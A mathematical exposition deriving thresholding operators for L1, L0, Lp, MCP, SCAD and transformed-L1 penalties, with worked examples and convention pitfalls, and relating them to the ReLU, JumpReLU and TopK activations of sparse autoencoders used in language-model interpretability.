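# Thresholding operators of non-convex sparsity penalties and the activation functions of sparse autoencoders

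## Sparse autoencoders, sparsity penalties and proximal operators

A thresholding operator is a function that returns zero for small inputs and either the input itself or a reduced version of it for larger ones. In statistics and signal processing, such functions arise from an optimisation problem whose solution balances closeness to the input against a penalty that is lowest at zero. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that interpretability researchers use to break a language model's internal state into separate features, have similarly shaped activation functions. One can therefore ask which penalty a given autoencoder implicitly minimises, and which activation function corresponds to a given penalty.

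### What a sparse autoencoder computes

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Call this activation vector x and say it has n entries. An SAE redescribes x as a list of M feature strengths, with M much larger than n and nearly all of the strengths equal to zero. Up to a change of letters, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it by three equations:

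u = W x + b_enc

z = σ(u)

x̂ = D z + b

The encoder's linear output u is the pre-activation, σ is the activation function, and z is the code. The decoder is linear. Its matrix D is the dictionary, and the columns of D, the atoms d₁, …, d_M, are the feature directions. Training adjusts W, D and the two bias vectors on a large sample of activation vectors so as to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z),

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight λ times a sparsity penalty S. (Some SAEs drop the penalty and get their sparsity from σ alone.) Three choices of σ matter here:

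ReLU(u) = max(u, 0)

JumpReLU_θ(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise, for a threshold θ > 0

TopK_k(u)ᵢ = max(uᵢ, 0) if uᵢ is among the k largest entries of u, and 0 otherwise

For u = (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5), ReLU gives (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0), JumpReLU with θ = 1 gives (3, 1.2, 0, 0), and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0).

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret x entry by entry. The superposition hypothesis, which motivates *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation. It holds that the model represents far more concepts than x has dimensions, each as a direction, and that the directions can overlap without much harm because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If that is right, the natural description of x is a sparse code, a short list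 of directions with a strength for each, which D and z supply. Researchers then use the features to trace how a model arrives at an output, or to steer the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

A short code with a low error is only a proxy for what SAE researchers want. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible vector its own atom, but would explain nothing. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) adds that the features an SAE finds reflect the method's assumptions as well as the network's structure. The penalty encodes some of those assumptions, so it is useful to know exactly what it does.

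### The sparse coding problem

Set the encoder aside, hold D and b fixed, and ask which code would be best for a given x. This is the sparse coding problem, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write as

minimise over z: ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z).

An SAE's encoder computes its code in a single pass. This code is not guaranteed to match the solution of the sparse coding problem, which is the z that minimizes the objective over all possible codes.

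The natural choice of R is the L0 count, ‖z‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in z. It measures sparsity directly and does not depend on how large the nonzero entries are. However, minimising it means choosing a support (a set of features allowed to be active), and with 32,768 features and 32 of them active there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible supports. No efficient method seems to exist for the general problem. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) recounts a proof by Natarajan that finding the vector with the fewest nonzero entries, among those that meet a given error bound, is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for every instance would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible.

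The usual substitute is the L1 norm, ‖z‖₁ = Σ|zᵢ|. It is convex, so with D fixed, every local minimum of the problem is global and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery* (Wen, Chu and colleagues, 2018) notes that minimizing the L1 norm also recovers the true sparse signal with high probability under certain conditions.

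Minimizing the L1 norm does not always give the sparsest code. Suppose the dictionary contains the three coordinate directions in three-dimensional space and the unit vectors (6, 3, −2)/7 and (−3, −2, 6)/7. The last two add up to x = (3, 1, 4)/7, so x has an exact code with two nonzero entries, both equal to 1, whose L1 norm is 2. It also has an exact code with three nonzero entries, 3/7, 1/7 and 4/7, whose L1 norm is only 8/7. Of these two codes, the less sparse one has the lower L1 norm. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l_0 and l_1 Penalized Regression* (2015) reports that greedy searches aimed at the L0 objective gave sparser results than L1 did in all its experiments. The NP-hardness of L0 minimization concerns the worst case, and approximate methods often do fine.

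The convexity argument is weaker for SAEs because training also learns D and the encoder, and the joint problem is not convex in general. In practice, L1 is useful because it has a slope at every nonzero code entry, whereas the L0 count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no signal. But L1 depends on magnitudes, so an SAE could reduce its penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking z and scaling up D to match. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every atom at unit length, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead*. The L0 count doesn't need this constraint because rescaling z leaves it unchanged.

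### Proximal operators, one coordinate at a time

The sparse coding problem is hard because the atoms overlap: how useful one feature is depends on which others are active. Take the overlap away and it becomes easy, even with L0. Suppose the columns of D are orthonormal, meaning of unit length and at right angles to each other, and let u = Dᵀ(x − b). Then expanding the square gives

‖x − b − Dz‖² = ‖z − u‖² + a constant that does not involve z,

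and the problem reduces to minimising ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z). The map from u to the minimising z is the proximal operator of λR:

prox_λR(u) = argmin over z of ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z).

Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, describe the proximal operator's output as a compromise between making the penalty small and staying near u. For the kind of convex penalty they treat, the proximal objective has exactly one minimiser. With a non-convex penalty, it can have more than one at isolated inputs, and one of them must then be chosen as the output.

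An SAE has more atoms than dimensions, so its atoms cannot all be orthogonal, and applying the operator once to u generally only approximates the best code. The operator still matters for SAEs because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are proximal operators, as Zhu and colleagues show.

Most penalties of interest are sums over coordinates, R(z) = Σ r(zᵢ). Both L0 and L1 have this form: for L0, r is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else, and for L1, r(z) = |z|. The squared distance is a sum over coordinates too, so the whole objective splits:

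½‖z − u‖² + λR(z) = Σ [½(zᵢ − uᵢ)² + λr(zᵢ)].

Each bracket contains exactly one unknown, which appears in no other bracket, so we can minimise the sum by minimising each bracket separately. The vector operator therefore applies the same scalar function to every entry of u, and a single plot of output against input can describe it even with millions of features. TopK will need separate handling because it caps the total number of nonzero entries, so whether one entry is kept depends on the others.

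### Soft thresholding, derived from L1

For L1 the one-variable problem is to minimise

h(z) = ½(z − u)² + λ|z|.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so the cases go separately.

- For z > 0 the derivative is z − u + λ. It vanishes at z = u − λ, which is positive only when u > λ.
- For z < 0 the derivative is z − u − λ. It vanishes at z = u + λ, which is negative only when u < −λ.
- At z = 0 the slope just to the right is λ − u and the slope just to the left is −λ − u. Zero is the minimum when h does not fall in either direction, so the right slope must be at least zero and the left slope at most zero. Both hold exactly when |u| ≤ λ.

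Since h is convex, whichever point passes its test is the global minimum. Put together,

prox(u) = sign(u)·max(|u| − λ, 0).

This is soft thresholding. If the code may not go negative, as in most SAEs, only the upper half survives: max(u − λ, 0).

When λ = 1 and u = 3, leaving the input unchanged gives h(3) = 0 + 3 = 3. Shrinking it to 2 gives h(2) = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and shrinking it to 1 gives h(1) = 2 + 1 = 3. The minimum is at 2, which is the output. When u = 0.8, the minimum is at zero, where h(0) = 0.32, and h is already higher at 0.1, where h(0.1) = 0.345.

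The threshold θ, the input magnitude below which the output is zero, equals the penalty weight λ here, but not for every penalty. For the L0 count, Wen and colleagues give a threshold of √(2λ).

### The factor of one half

Threshold formulas depend on whether the squared error has a factor of ½, and the literature is inconsistent about including it. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change its minimiser, so minimising (z − u)² + c·r(z) is equivalent to minimising ½(z − u)² + (c/2)·r(z). A coefficient c in a source that omits the ½ therefore corresponds to λ = c/2. For example, with an L1 penalty, c = 1 and an input u = 3, the output is 2.5, whereas using λ = 1 by mistake would give 2.

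Some SAE work, such as *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024), also divides the squared error by the dimension n. Multiplying that paper's loss by n/2 gives λ = cn/2. Its experiments used c = 0.002 and n = 512, so the seemingly small coefficient corresponds to λ = 0.512.

| Source | Squared-error term and penalty, as written for one variable | λ with the ½ in place |
|---|---|---|
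| Zhu and colleagues; Wen and colleagues | ½(z − u)² + λr(z) | λ |
| Parikh and Boyd | (1/2λ)(z − u)² + r(z) | λ |
| Dorrell | (z − u)² + 2λ\|z\| | λ |
| Gao and colleagues (ReLU baseline); Rajamanoharan and colleagues (ReLU baseline) | (z − u)² + c\|z\| | c/2 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Jumping Ahead*) | (z − u)² + c·r(z), with r the L0 count | c/2 |
| Wright and Sharkey | (z − u)²/n + c\|z\| | cn/2 |

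All formulas below keep the ½. Even after conversion, λ values from two papers are comparable only if the activations have the same scale. An L1 threshold is a length in activation space, so if the vectors are twice as large, the same λ gives a threshold half as large relative to them.

### Shrinkage

Soft thresholding sets small inputs to zero, as intended, but it also reduces the magnitude of every remaining input by λ. This unwanted effect, called shrinkage, removes a larger fraction of a weak feature's strength than of a strong one's. With λ = 1, an input of 1.5 becomes 0.5, losing two thirds of its value, while an input of 10 becomes 9, losing a tenth.

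The decoder is linear, so a code that is too small gives a reconstruction that is too small. If m orthogonal features of unit length are active, all above the threshold, shrinkage alone adds mλ² to the squared error. This shrinkage does not make the code sparser, since the same features would be active without it.

The shrinkage comes from the training loss, not the activation function. Plain ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, but an encoder trained to minimise error plus an L1 penalty learns to produce codes that are too low. Wright and Sharkey work this out for a single feature of true strength g with a unit-length atom. The loss is then the same one-variable problem as above, and the learned strength is g − cn/2 (g − λ in the ½ convention) if g is larger than the amount subtracted. Otherwise, the learned strength is zero.

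Trained SAEs do show this shrinkage. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, Wright and Sharkey found that reconstructions had on average 84 to 89 percent of the input's norm in every layer but the last. These figures somewhat overstate the shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in their work on gated SAEs, an imperfect reconstruction has a smaller mean squared norm than its input even when it has no bias towards zero. They instead use the rescaling factor that minimises the reconstruction error. An unbiased SAE needs no rescaling, but their L1-trained SAEs needed scaling up, and more so as λ rose.

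A more direct test, from Gao and colleagues, freezes the set of active features on each input and re-optimises only their strengths for reconstruction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran it on a synthetic model with known features, comparing an L1 and a TopK SAE with about four active features each. Re-optimising raised the L1 strengths by 22.5 percent on average and cut the squared error by 91.2 percent. For TopK, which trains without a penalty, it cut the error by 64.8 percent but barely changed the average strength (−0.05 percent). Since the error fell sharply in both SAEs, the sign of shrinkage is the systematic rise in the L1 strengths, not the drop in error alone.

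The single-feature formula predicts the size of the effect only roughly. Wright and Sharkey fine-tuned the decoder and a scale factor for each feature, without the penalty, and measured how much strength each feature regained. According to the formula, this amount should not depend on how strong a feature is or how often it fires. Its correlation with log strength was close to zero (−0.078), as predicted, but rose to 0.378 after controlling for frequency. Its correlation with log frequency was 0.569. The one-variable problem leaves out the interference between real features.

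Shrinkage accounts for less of L1's harm than one might guess. The same fine-tuning cut the squared error by about 9 percent. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text), and the fine-tuning removed 24 percent of that increase. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar result on a one-layer model. They froze an L1-trained SAE's directions and learned new scales and shifts for its feature strengths, which removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the advantage of their gated design. They attribute this to the penalty also distorting the directions that the encoder and decoder learn, which later rescaling cannot repair. This is a reason to change the penalty before training. Non-convex penalties shrink strong features less because they grow more slowly than L1 at large values.

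## Deriving hard and half thresholding from the L0 and Lp penalties

For L1, a point that passes the derivative test is the global minimum. For penalties that grow more slowly than L1, it may not be, because the objective can have two local minima, one at zero and one at a positive value. Derivatives alone do not show which is lower, so we have to compare the objective's values at the two points.

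### The procedure

Take a penalty r that is symmetric, equals zero at z = 0 and never decreases as |z| grows. The one-variable objective is again

h(z) = ½(z − u)² + λr(z).

Flipping the sign of u flips the sign of the solution, so we only need to consider u > 0. The solution then lies between 0 and u, because a negative z has the same penalty as −z but a larger error, and a z above u has a larger error than u and at least as large a penalty.

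1. Find the positive stationary points, which are the solutions of z + λr′(z) = u. If there are none, the output is zero.
2. Keep the largest one and call it z₊. The penalties below give at most two. When there are two, the smaller is a local maximum, the hump between the dip at zero and the dip at z₊.
3. Compare h(z₊) with h(0) = ½u². The output is whichever of z₊ and 0 has the lower cost.
4. The input at which the two costs tie is the threshold θ. The value of z₊ at that input is the height of the jump.

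Zhang and Xin (2014), in *Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty*, follow the same steps for the transformed L1 penalty, but they need to compare objective values only when λ is large.

There is a shortcut to step 4. Expanding the squares shows that h(z) < h(0) exactly when

u > z/2 + λr(z)/z.

As u rises, the first positive z to match the objective value at zero is the one that minimizes z/2 + λr(z)/z. The minimum value is the threshold θ, and the z that attains it is the jump height. For L1 the expression is z/2 + λ, which has no minimum at a positive z but approaches λ as z shrinks to zero, so the threshold is the usual λ and there is no jump.

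### The L0 count and hard thresholding

Under the L0 count every nonzero z has the same penalty, λ. The best nonzero choice is therefore z = u, which has no error and costs exactly λ. Choosing zero costs u²/2, so

prox(u) = u if |u| > √(2λ), and 0 if |u| < √(2λ).

This is hard thresholding. At |u| = √(2λ) the two values are equal, and implementations usually return zero. Above the threshold the output equals the input, so there is no shrinkage.

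With λ = 1 the threshold is about 1.414. For an input of 1.2, the objective is 0.72 at zero and 1 at the input value, so the output is 0. For an input of 1.5, the objective is 1.125 at zero and 1 at the input value, so the output is 1.5, whereas soft thresholding with the same λ would return 0.5. In a sparse code with orthonormal atoms, each active feature adds a fixed penalty of λ, so a feature is worth including if leaving it out would add more than λ to half the squared error.

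Hard thresholding never outputs a value strictly between 0 and √(2λ). Such an interval of missing values is called an image gap. If the code must be nonnegative, only the positive half of the operator remains, which has the shape of JumpReLU.

### The Lp penalties

The penalty r(z) = |z|^p, with p between 0 and 1, lies between the L0 count and L1. Summed over coordinates, it is the p-th power of the Lp quasi-norm ("quasi" because the triangle inequality fails). The expression to minimise is now z/2 + λz^(p−1). Its derivative, ½ − λ(1−p)z^(p−2), vanishes at the jump height

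ρ = (2λ(1−p))^(1/(2−p)).

At this point λρ^(p−2) = 1/(2(1−p)), and putting that back into the expression gives the threshold:

θ = ρ/2 + ρ/(2(1−p)) = ρ·(2−p)/(2(1−p)).

Shen and Yu (2026) state the same two formulas in *Exact Series and Error-Controlled Evaluation of the Nonconvex ℓp Proximity Operator*. For inputs above θ, the output is the larger root of z + λp·z^(p−1) = u. The table gives values for λ = 1.

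| p | Jump height ρ | Threshold θ | Output for u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.188 | 1.486 | 2.834 |
| 1/2 (half) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.695 |
| 2/3 | 0.738 | 1.476 | 2.509 |
| 0.9 | 0.232 | 1.273 | 2.167 |
| 1 (soft) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The threshold hardly changes between p = 0 and p = 2/3, and its peak at p = 1/2 is particular to λ = 1. But as p rises, the jump in the output at the threshold gets smaller and the shrinkage above it gets larger.

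By the root equation, the output falls short of the input by λp·z^(p−1), which decreases as z grows, so stronger inputs shrink less. With p = 1/2 and λ = 1, the shortfall is 0.5 just above the threshold, 0.305 at an input of 3 and 0.159 at an input of 10. With L1 and the same λ, it is 1 everywhere above the threshold. Shen and Yu prove that above the jump the output rises with a slope greater than 1 but at most 1/(1 − p/2), which is 4/3 for p = 1/2. The shortfall keeps shrinking as the input grows but never reaches zero, so Lp penalties reduce the bias against strong features but, unlike L0, do not remove it.

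The jump height is also a lower bound on the magnitude of any nonzero output. As Zhou, Xiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Lq (0 ≤ q < 1) Norm Regularized Optimization*, this bound depends only on λ and p. A smaller nonzero value from an implementation therefore suggests a bug or an iteration that stopped too early.

### Why an infinite slope at zero forces a jump

The slope of |z|^p, which is p·z^(p−1) for positive z, grows without bound as z approaches zero. Moving from 0 to a small positive z lowers the squared-error term by roughly uz and raises the penalty term by λz^p. The ratio of the penalty increase to the error reduction is about λz^(p−1)/u, which goes to infinity as z shrinks. So for every input, however large, the objective is higher at all sufficiently small nonzero values of z than at zero, which makes zero a local minimum.

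A large enough input must still give a nonzero output. For example, z = 1 gives a lower objective than z = 0 once u > ½ + λ. Values just above zero are never optimal, so the output cannot grow gradually from zero. It stays at zero until the objective's other local minimum is equally low, then jumps to that minimum.

This argument requires only that r(z)/z goes to infinity as z approaches zero while r stays finite. It therefore extends beyond powers of z to every penalty with an infinite slope at zero, and to L0, for which r(z)/z = 1/z. It does not apply to L1, whose slope at zero is 1. Once u exceeds λ, arbitrarily small positive values of z give a lower L1 objective than z = 0, so the output can increase continuously from zero.

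The operator is guaranteed to be continuous if the quadratic ½(z − u)² curves upward enough to outweigh the penalty's downward bend and make the whole objective strictly convex. A finite slope at zero does not guarantee this, because the penalty may still bend so sharply that the objective has two local minima. No quadratic can outweigh the bend of |z|^p, whose second derivative goes to minus infinity at zero. *Demixing Sparse Signals from Nonlinear Observations using Generalized Non-convex Regularization* (Takbiri, 2026) uses a finite slope at zero and a limit on the bend as conditions for statistical recovery guarantees. MCP, the penalty behind firm thresholding, meets both conditions, but the Lp penalties meet neither, so the guarantees do not cover them.

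A jump at θ makes the operator sensitive to small changes in its input, because two inputs on either side of θ can be arbitrarily close, yet their outputs differ by at least ρ. Woodworth and Chartrand (2015), in *Compressed Sensing Recovery via Nonconvex Shrinkage Penalties*, note that this discontinuity makes hard thresholding very unstable inside ADMM, a common algorithm that splits an optimisation problem into simpler subproblems and alternates between them.

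### Half thresholding

When p = 1/2, we have 2λ(1−p) = λ and 1/(2−p) = 2/3, so the jump height is λ^(2/3). The factor (2−p)/(2(1−p)) is 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5·λ^(2/3). For λ = 1, the threshold is u = 1.5, where the objective is the same at z = 0 (½·1.5² = 1.125) and z = 1 (½·0.5² + √1 = 1.125), as expected. At u = 1.6, the objective is 1.17 at the positive minimum, z ≈ 1.13, and 1.28 at z = 0, so the output is 1.13.

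The output above the threshold has a closed form. The stationarity condition is z − u + λ/(2√z) = 0, and writing s = √z turns it into a cubic:

s³ − us + λ/2 = 0.

Substitute s = 2√(u/3)·cos α. By the identity 4cos³α − 3cos α = cos 3α, the cubic becomes

cos 3α = −(λ/4)·(u/3)^(−3/2).

The largest root comes from the smallest non-negative α, and squaring it gives z. For |u| > 1.5·λ^(2/3), the half thresholding operator is therefore

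prox(u) = (2u/3)·(1 + cos(2π/3 − (2/3)φ)), with φ = arccos((λ/4)·(|u|/3)^(−3/2)),

and for smaller inputs it is zero. At λ = 1 and u = 1.5, φ is π/4, the outer cosine is cos(π/2) = 0, and the output is 1, in agreement with the jump height.

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2012) introduced this operator in *L1/2 regularization*, and the formula above converts it to the scaling with the ½. The original version, which Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2013) restate in *L1/2 Regularization*, minimises (z − u)² + c√|z|. Its formula has c/8 where the one above has λ/4, and its threshold is (∛54/4)·c^(2/3). Setting c = 2λ makes the threshold 1.5·λ^(2/3), because ∛54·∛4 = ∛216 = 6.

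The case p = 1/2 has received attention partly because it has a closed form. It also has some empirical support, since Xu and colleagues mapped when L1/2 and L1 recover sparse signals and found L1/2 superior. How L1/2 compares with L0 depends on the dictionary. In Zhang and Xin's signal-recovery tests, half thresholding did better than hard thresholding with random Gaussian matrices, but came clearly last with matrices whose columns were highly correlated. The second result is a reason for caution about using half thresholding in SAEs, whose dictionaries contain many overlapping atoms.

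### Other values of p

Zhang and Xin list p = 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 as the only values with closed-form operators. The reason is the degree of the polynomial. Suppose p = r/s in lowest terms, where r and s are now whole numbers, and write t = z^(1/s). The stationarity condition becomes

t^(2s−r) − u·t^(s−r) + λp = 0.

For p = 1/2 the degree 2s − r is 3, and for p = 2/3 it is 4. Every other fraction between 0 and 1 gives degree 5 or more, where no general formula in terms of roots exists. For p = 2/3 and u above the threshold 2(2λ/3)^(3/4), Zhou and colleagues give

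prox(u) = (1/8)·(√ψ + √(2u/√ψ − ψ))³,

where ψ = (u²/2 + q)^(1/3) + (u²/2 − q)^(1/3) and q = √(u⁴/4 − (8λ/9)³).

"Closed form" here means an expression in ordinary roots and trigonometric functions. Shen and Yu derive a power series in λp·u^(p−2) that works for every p between 0 and 1, and they rewrite it as a finite sum of hypergeometric functions when p is rational. For strong inputs, the first term of the series gives a shrinkage of about λp·u^(p−1). More general published formulas are worth checking, since Woodworth and Chartrand report that one expression in the literature for the Lp operator is incorrect.

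For computation a closed form is hardly necessary. First compare |u| with θ, and return zero if it is smaller. Otherwise solve

F(z) = z − |u| + λp·z^(p−1) = 0

on the interval from ρ to |u|, and restore the sign. F increases throughout this interval, from zero or below at ρ to a positive value at |u|, so bisection always finds the root. Newton's method is faster. Because F is also convex, starting from z = |u| brings the iterates down to the correct root without overshooting it. With p = 0.8, λ = 1 and u = 2 (the threshold is 1.398), the iterates are 2, 1.2514, 1.2328, and further steps leave the fourth decimal unchanged. Zhou and colleagues report that Newton's method usually needs fewer than five iterations.

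Shen and Yu tested the solvers on 135 combinations of p, λ and input, with p as high as 0.999 and some inputs only one part in ten billion above the threshold. Bisection and a safeguarded Newton method reached an accuracy of 10⁻¹¹ relative to the input in all 135. The series reached it in 129, and all six failures had p = 0.999 and an input very close to the threshold. The series converges slowly there, although the root is well behaved.

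### Errors in practice

The most tempting mistake is to stop at step 2 and return the largest stationary point whenever one exists. With p = 1/2 and λ = 1, a positive local minimum appears once u passes 1.19, well below the true threshold of 1.5. At u = 1.3, this minimum is at z ≈ 0.704 and has an objective value of 1.017, compared with 0.845 at zero. Gradient descent started from z = u converges to 0.704. Shen and Yu show that this gap between the two thresholds exists for every p between 0 and 1. It is equally easy to return zero when the positive minimum is correct. Zero is always a local minimum, so descent started close enough to it ends there even at u = 3, where the right answer is 2.695. Only comparing the objective values at the two points catches this error, because zero satisfies the derivative condition for every input.

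When atoms overlap, the full sparse coding problem has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The iterative half thresholding algorithm alternates between taking a gradient step on the reconstruction error and applying the half thresholding operator. Zeng and colleagues prove that it converges to a local minimum under certain conditions, but they consider it hardly possible to identify the global minimum.

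Another mistake is to read the penalty weight λ as the threshold θ, as one can for L1. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 for soft thresholding, 0.070 for half and 0.141 for hard. A threshold of 0.5 requires λ = 0.5 for L1, 0.192 for p = 1/2 and 0.125 for L0. Notation can add to the confusion. Woodworth and Chartrand use λ for the threshold when they define hard thresholding and for the penalty weight when they define the proximal operator, and connect the two through √(2λ). The documentation of CR-Sparse, a software library for sparse recovery, uses separate symbols for the weight and the threshold, which is safer. If all the activations double, keeping the same features active requires multiplying λ by 2 for L1, by 2.83 for p = 1/2 and by 4 for L0.

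Mixing scalings of the objective causes similar errors. The thresholds below are for the same operators, first under the objective ½(z − u)² + λr(z) and then under (z − u)² + c·r(z).

| Operator | Threshold with the ½ | Threshold without the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | λ | c/2 |
| 2/3 | 1.476·λ^(3/4) | 0.877·c^(3/4) |
| Half | 1.5·λ^(2/3) | 0.945·c^(2/3) |
| Hard | √(2λ) | √c |

At λ = 1, combining the threshold 0.945 from the last column with the cosine formula for the ½ scaling gives wrong results. For inputs between 0.945 and 1.19, the arccosine's argument exceeds 1, and the code returns an error or NaN. Inputs between 1.19 and 1.5 are worse because the code returns plausible outputs that are only local minima.

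Two other conventions change the threshold. A theorem by Marjanovic and Solo, quoted in *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex lp-ball projection problems* (2022), puts a weight μ on |z|^p/p, so λ = μ/p. As p goes to 0, the threshold goes to infinity if μ is fixed, but to √(2λ) if λ is fixed. In iterative algorithms, the operator applied after a gradient step of size η on ½‖x − Dz − b‖² has weight ηλ, so the hard threshold is √(2ηλ).

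The tie test catches most of these errors by checking that zero and the stated jump height give the same objective value at the stated threshold. *Iterative thresholding algorithm based on non-convex method for modified lp-norm regularization minimization* (2018), which leaves out the ½, gives two different constants for the p = 2/3 threshold in consecutive lines of one formula. At c = 1, the two thresholds are 0.877 and 0.658, and the jump height in this scaling, (c/3)^(3/4), is 0.439. For an input of 0.877, the objective is 0.770 at both zero and 0.439, so 0.877 is the correct threshold. For an input of 0.658, the objective is 0.433 at zero and 0.625 at the jump height.

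## Deriving firm thresholding and the transformed-L1 operator

The Lp penalties with p between 0 and 1 lie between L0 and L1, but their infinite slope at zero makes the thresholding operator jump. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) and the transformed L1 penalty (TL1) have a finite slope at zero, and each has a parameter that moves it between L1-like and L0-like behaviour. Over part of that parameter's range, the operator is continuous and still shrinks large inputs much less than soft thresholding does. Both families have exact formulas for the operator at every parameter value.

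### MCP and firm thresholding

At a positive stationary point, u − z = λr′(z), so the shrinkage equals the slope of the penalty term at the output. A penalty that leaves strong inputs alone therefore has to level off. MCP, which Zhang introduced in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (2010), levels off at a steady rate. Its slope starts at θ and falls in a straight line to zero at z = γθ, where γ is the dial. Integrating the slope gives the whole penalty term, weight included:

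P(z) = θ|z| − z²/(2γ) for |z| ≤ γθ

P(z) = γθ²/2 for |z| > γθ.

In the form λr(z), this means λ = θ and r(z) = |z| − z²/(2γθ), up to a cap of γθ/2.

"Minimax" means that MCP keeps the fastest rate at which its slope falls as low as possible. Zhang calls this rate the maximum concavity, and it determines whether the operator jumps. Any penalty term whose slope starts at θ and reaches zero by z = γθ loses slope at an average rate of 1/γ over that distance, so its fastest rate is at least 1/γ. MCP attains this minimum because its slope falls at the constant rate 1/γ.

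To derive the operator for γ > 1, take u > 0 and differentiate h(z) = ½(z − u)² + P(z) on each piece.

- For 0 < z < γθ, h′(z) = (1 − 1/γ)z − (u − θ). This vanishes at z = γ(u − θ)/(γ − 1), which lies inside the piece when θ < u < γθ.
- For z > γθ, the penalty is constant and h′(z) = z − u. This vanishes at z = u, which lies inside the piece when u > γθ.

Because 1 − 1/γ is positive, h′ rises on both pieces, and the two expressions agree where they meet. So h is convex for z ≥ 0, and there is no second minimum to compare. If u ≤ θ, then h′ is positive for every z > 0 and the output is zero. Altogether,

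prox(u) = 0 if |u| ≤ θ

prox(u) = sign(u)·γ(|u| − θ)/(γ − 1) if θ < |u| ≤ γθ

prox(u) = u if |u| > γθ.

This is firm thresholding. The middle segment has slope γ/(γ − 1), and along it the shrinkage falls linearly from θ to zero. With θ = 1 and γ = 3, an input of 1.5 becomes 0.75, an input of 2 becomes 1.5, and inputs of 3 or more are unchanged. According to Woodworth and Chartrand, researchers used the operator to remove noise from signals before anyone knew which penalty it corresponded to.

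As γ grows, the slope of the middle segment approaches 1 and its end goes to infinity, so the operator approaches soft thresholding. As γ falls towards 1, the middle segment becomes steeper and narrower, and the operator approaches hard thresholding with threshold θ. At γ = 1, the quadratic terms in h cancel for 0 ≤ z ≤ θ and leave ½u² + (θ − u)z. When u = θ, this expression is constant in z, and Woodworth and Chartrand point out that every value from 0 to θ is therefore a minimiser.

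For γ < 1 the objective curves downward between 0 and γθ, so it has no minimum inside that interval. The only candidates are z = 0, with objective value u²/2, and z = u, with objective value γθ²/2. These values are equal at u = θ√γ. The operator is therefore hard thresholding with threshold θ√γ, which is lower than θ, and its output jumps from 0 to θ√γ there. An L0 penalty with λ = γθ²/2 gives the same operator.

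The three-part formula holds only for γ > 1, although the table of operators in Wen and colleagues gives it for MCP with any γ > 0. When γ < 1, an input between γθ and θ satisfies both the first condition, which returns zero, and the last, which returns the input. Zhang describes MCP as tending to the L0 penalty as γ goes to zero, but approaching an L0 penalty of weight λ requires θ to rise as √(2λ/γ). If θ stays fixed, the cap γθ²/2 also goes to zero and the penalty disappears. This limit isn't needed to obtain hard thresholding, which the operator already performs at γ = 1.

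The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) is older than MCP and related to it. Its slope stays at θ until z = θ, then falls linearly to zero at z = κθ for a parameter κ > 2. The operator therefore has an extra soft segment, where it subtracts θ from inputs between θ and 2θ. From there up to κθ it returns ((κ − 1)|u| − κθ)/(κ − 2) with the sign of u, and it leaves larger inputs unchanged. With θ = 1 and κ = 3, inputs of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 become 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Qu and Wang (2018), in *Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning*, list the three properties that SCAD was meant to combine: almost no bias for large values, exact zeros for small ones, and continuity. MCP also has all three and, for the same cut-off, bends more gently because its slope falls over the whole interval. In a simulated regression by Zhang with 40 relevant variables out of 200, MCP picked exactly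 the right variables in 83 percent of runs, SCAD in 45 percent and L1 in 1 percent, each at its best penalty weight. However, SCAD's lowest estimation error was slightly lower than MCP's (0.161 against 0.167).

### The transformed L1 penalty

TL1 is a smooth curve with no separate pieces:

r(z) = (a + 1)|z|/(a + |z|), with a > 0.

The TL1 penalty equals 1 at |z| = 1 for every a, and it levels off towards a + 1 as |z| grows. It approaches the L0 count as a goes to zero, and |z| as a grows. Its slope for positive z is a(a + 1)/(a + z)², which falls from (a + 1)/a towards zero but never reaches it, so TL1 always causes a little shrinkage.

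Zhang and Xin derive the operator from the stationarity condition z − u + λa(a + 1)/(a + z)² = 0. Multiplying by (a + z)² and writing η = a + z gives a cubic:

η³ − (a + u)η² + λa(a + 1) = 0.

Now substitute η = (a + u)/3 + (2/3)(a + u)·cos α. The first part of the substitution removes the squared term. The second part, by the same triple-angle identity that solved the half thresholding cubic, leaves

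cos 3α = 1 − 27λa(a + 1)/(2(a + u)³).

Call the arccosine of the right-hand side φ. The largest root has α = φ/3, so above the threshold

prox(u) = sign(u)·[(2/3)(a + |u|)·cos(φ/3) − 2a/3 + |u|/3], with φ = arccos(1 − 27λa(a + 1)/(2(a + |u|)³)).

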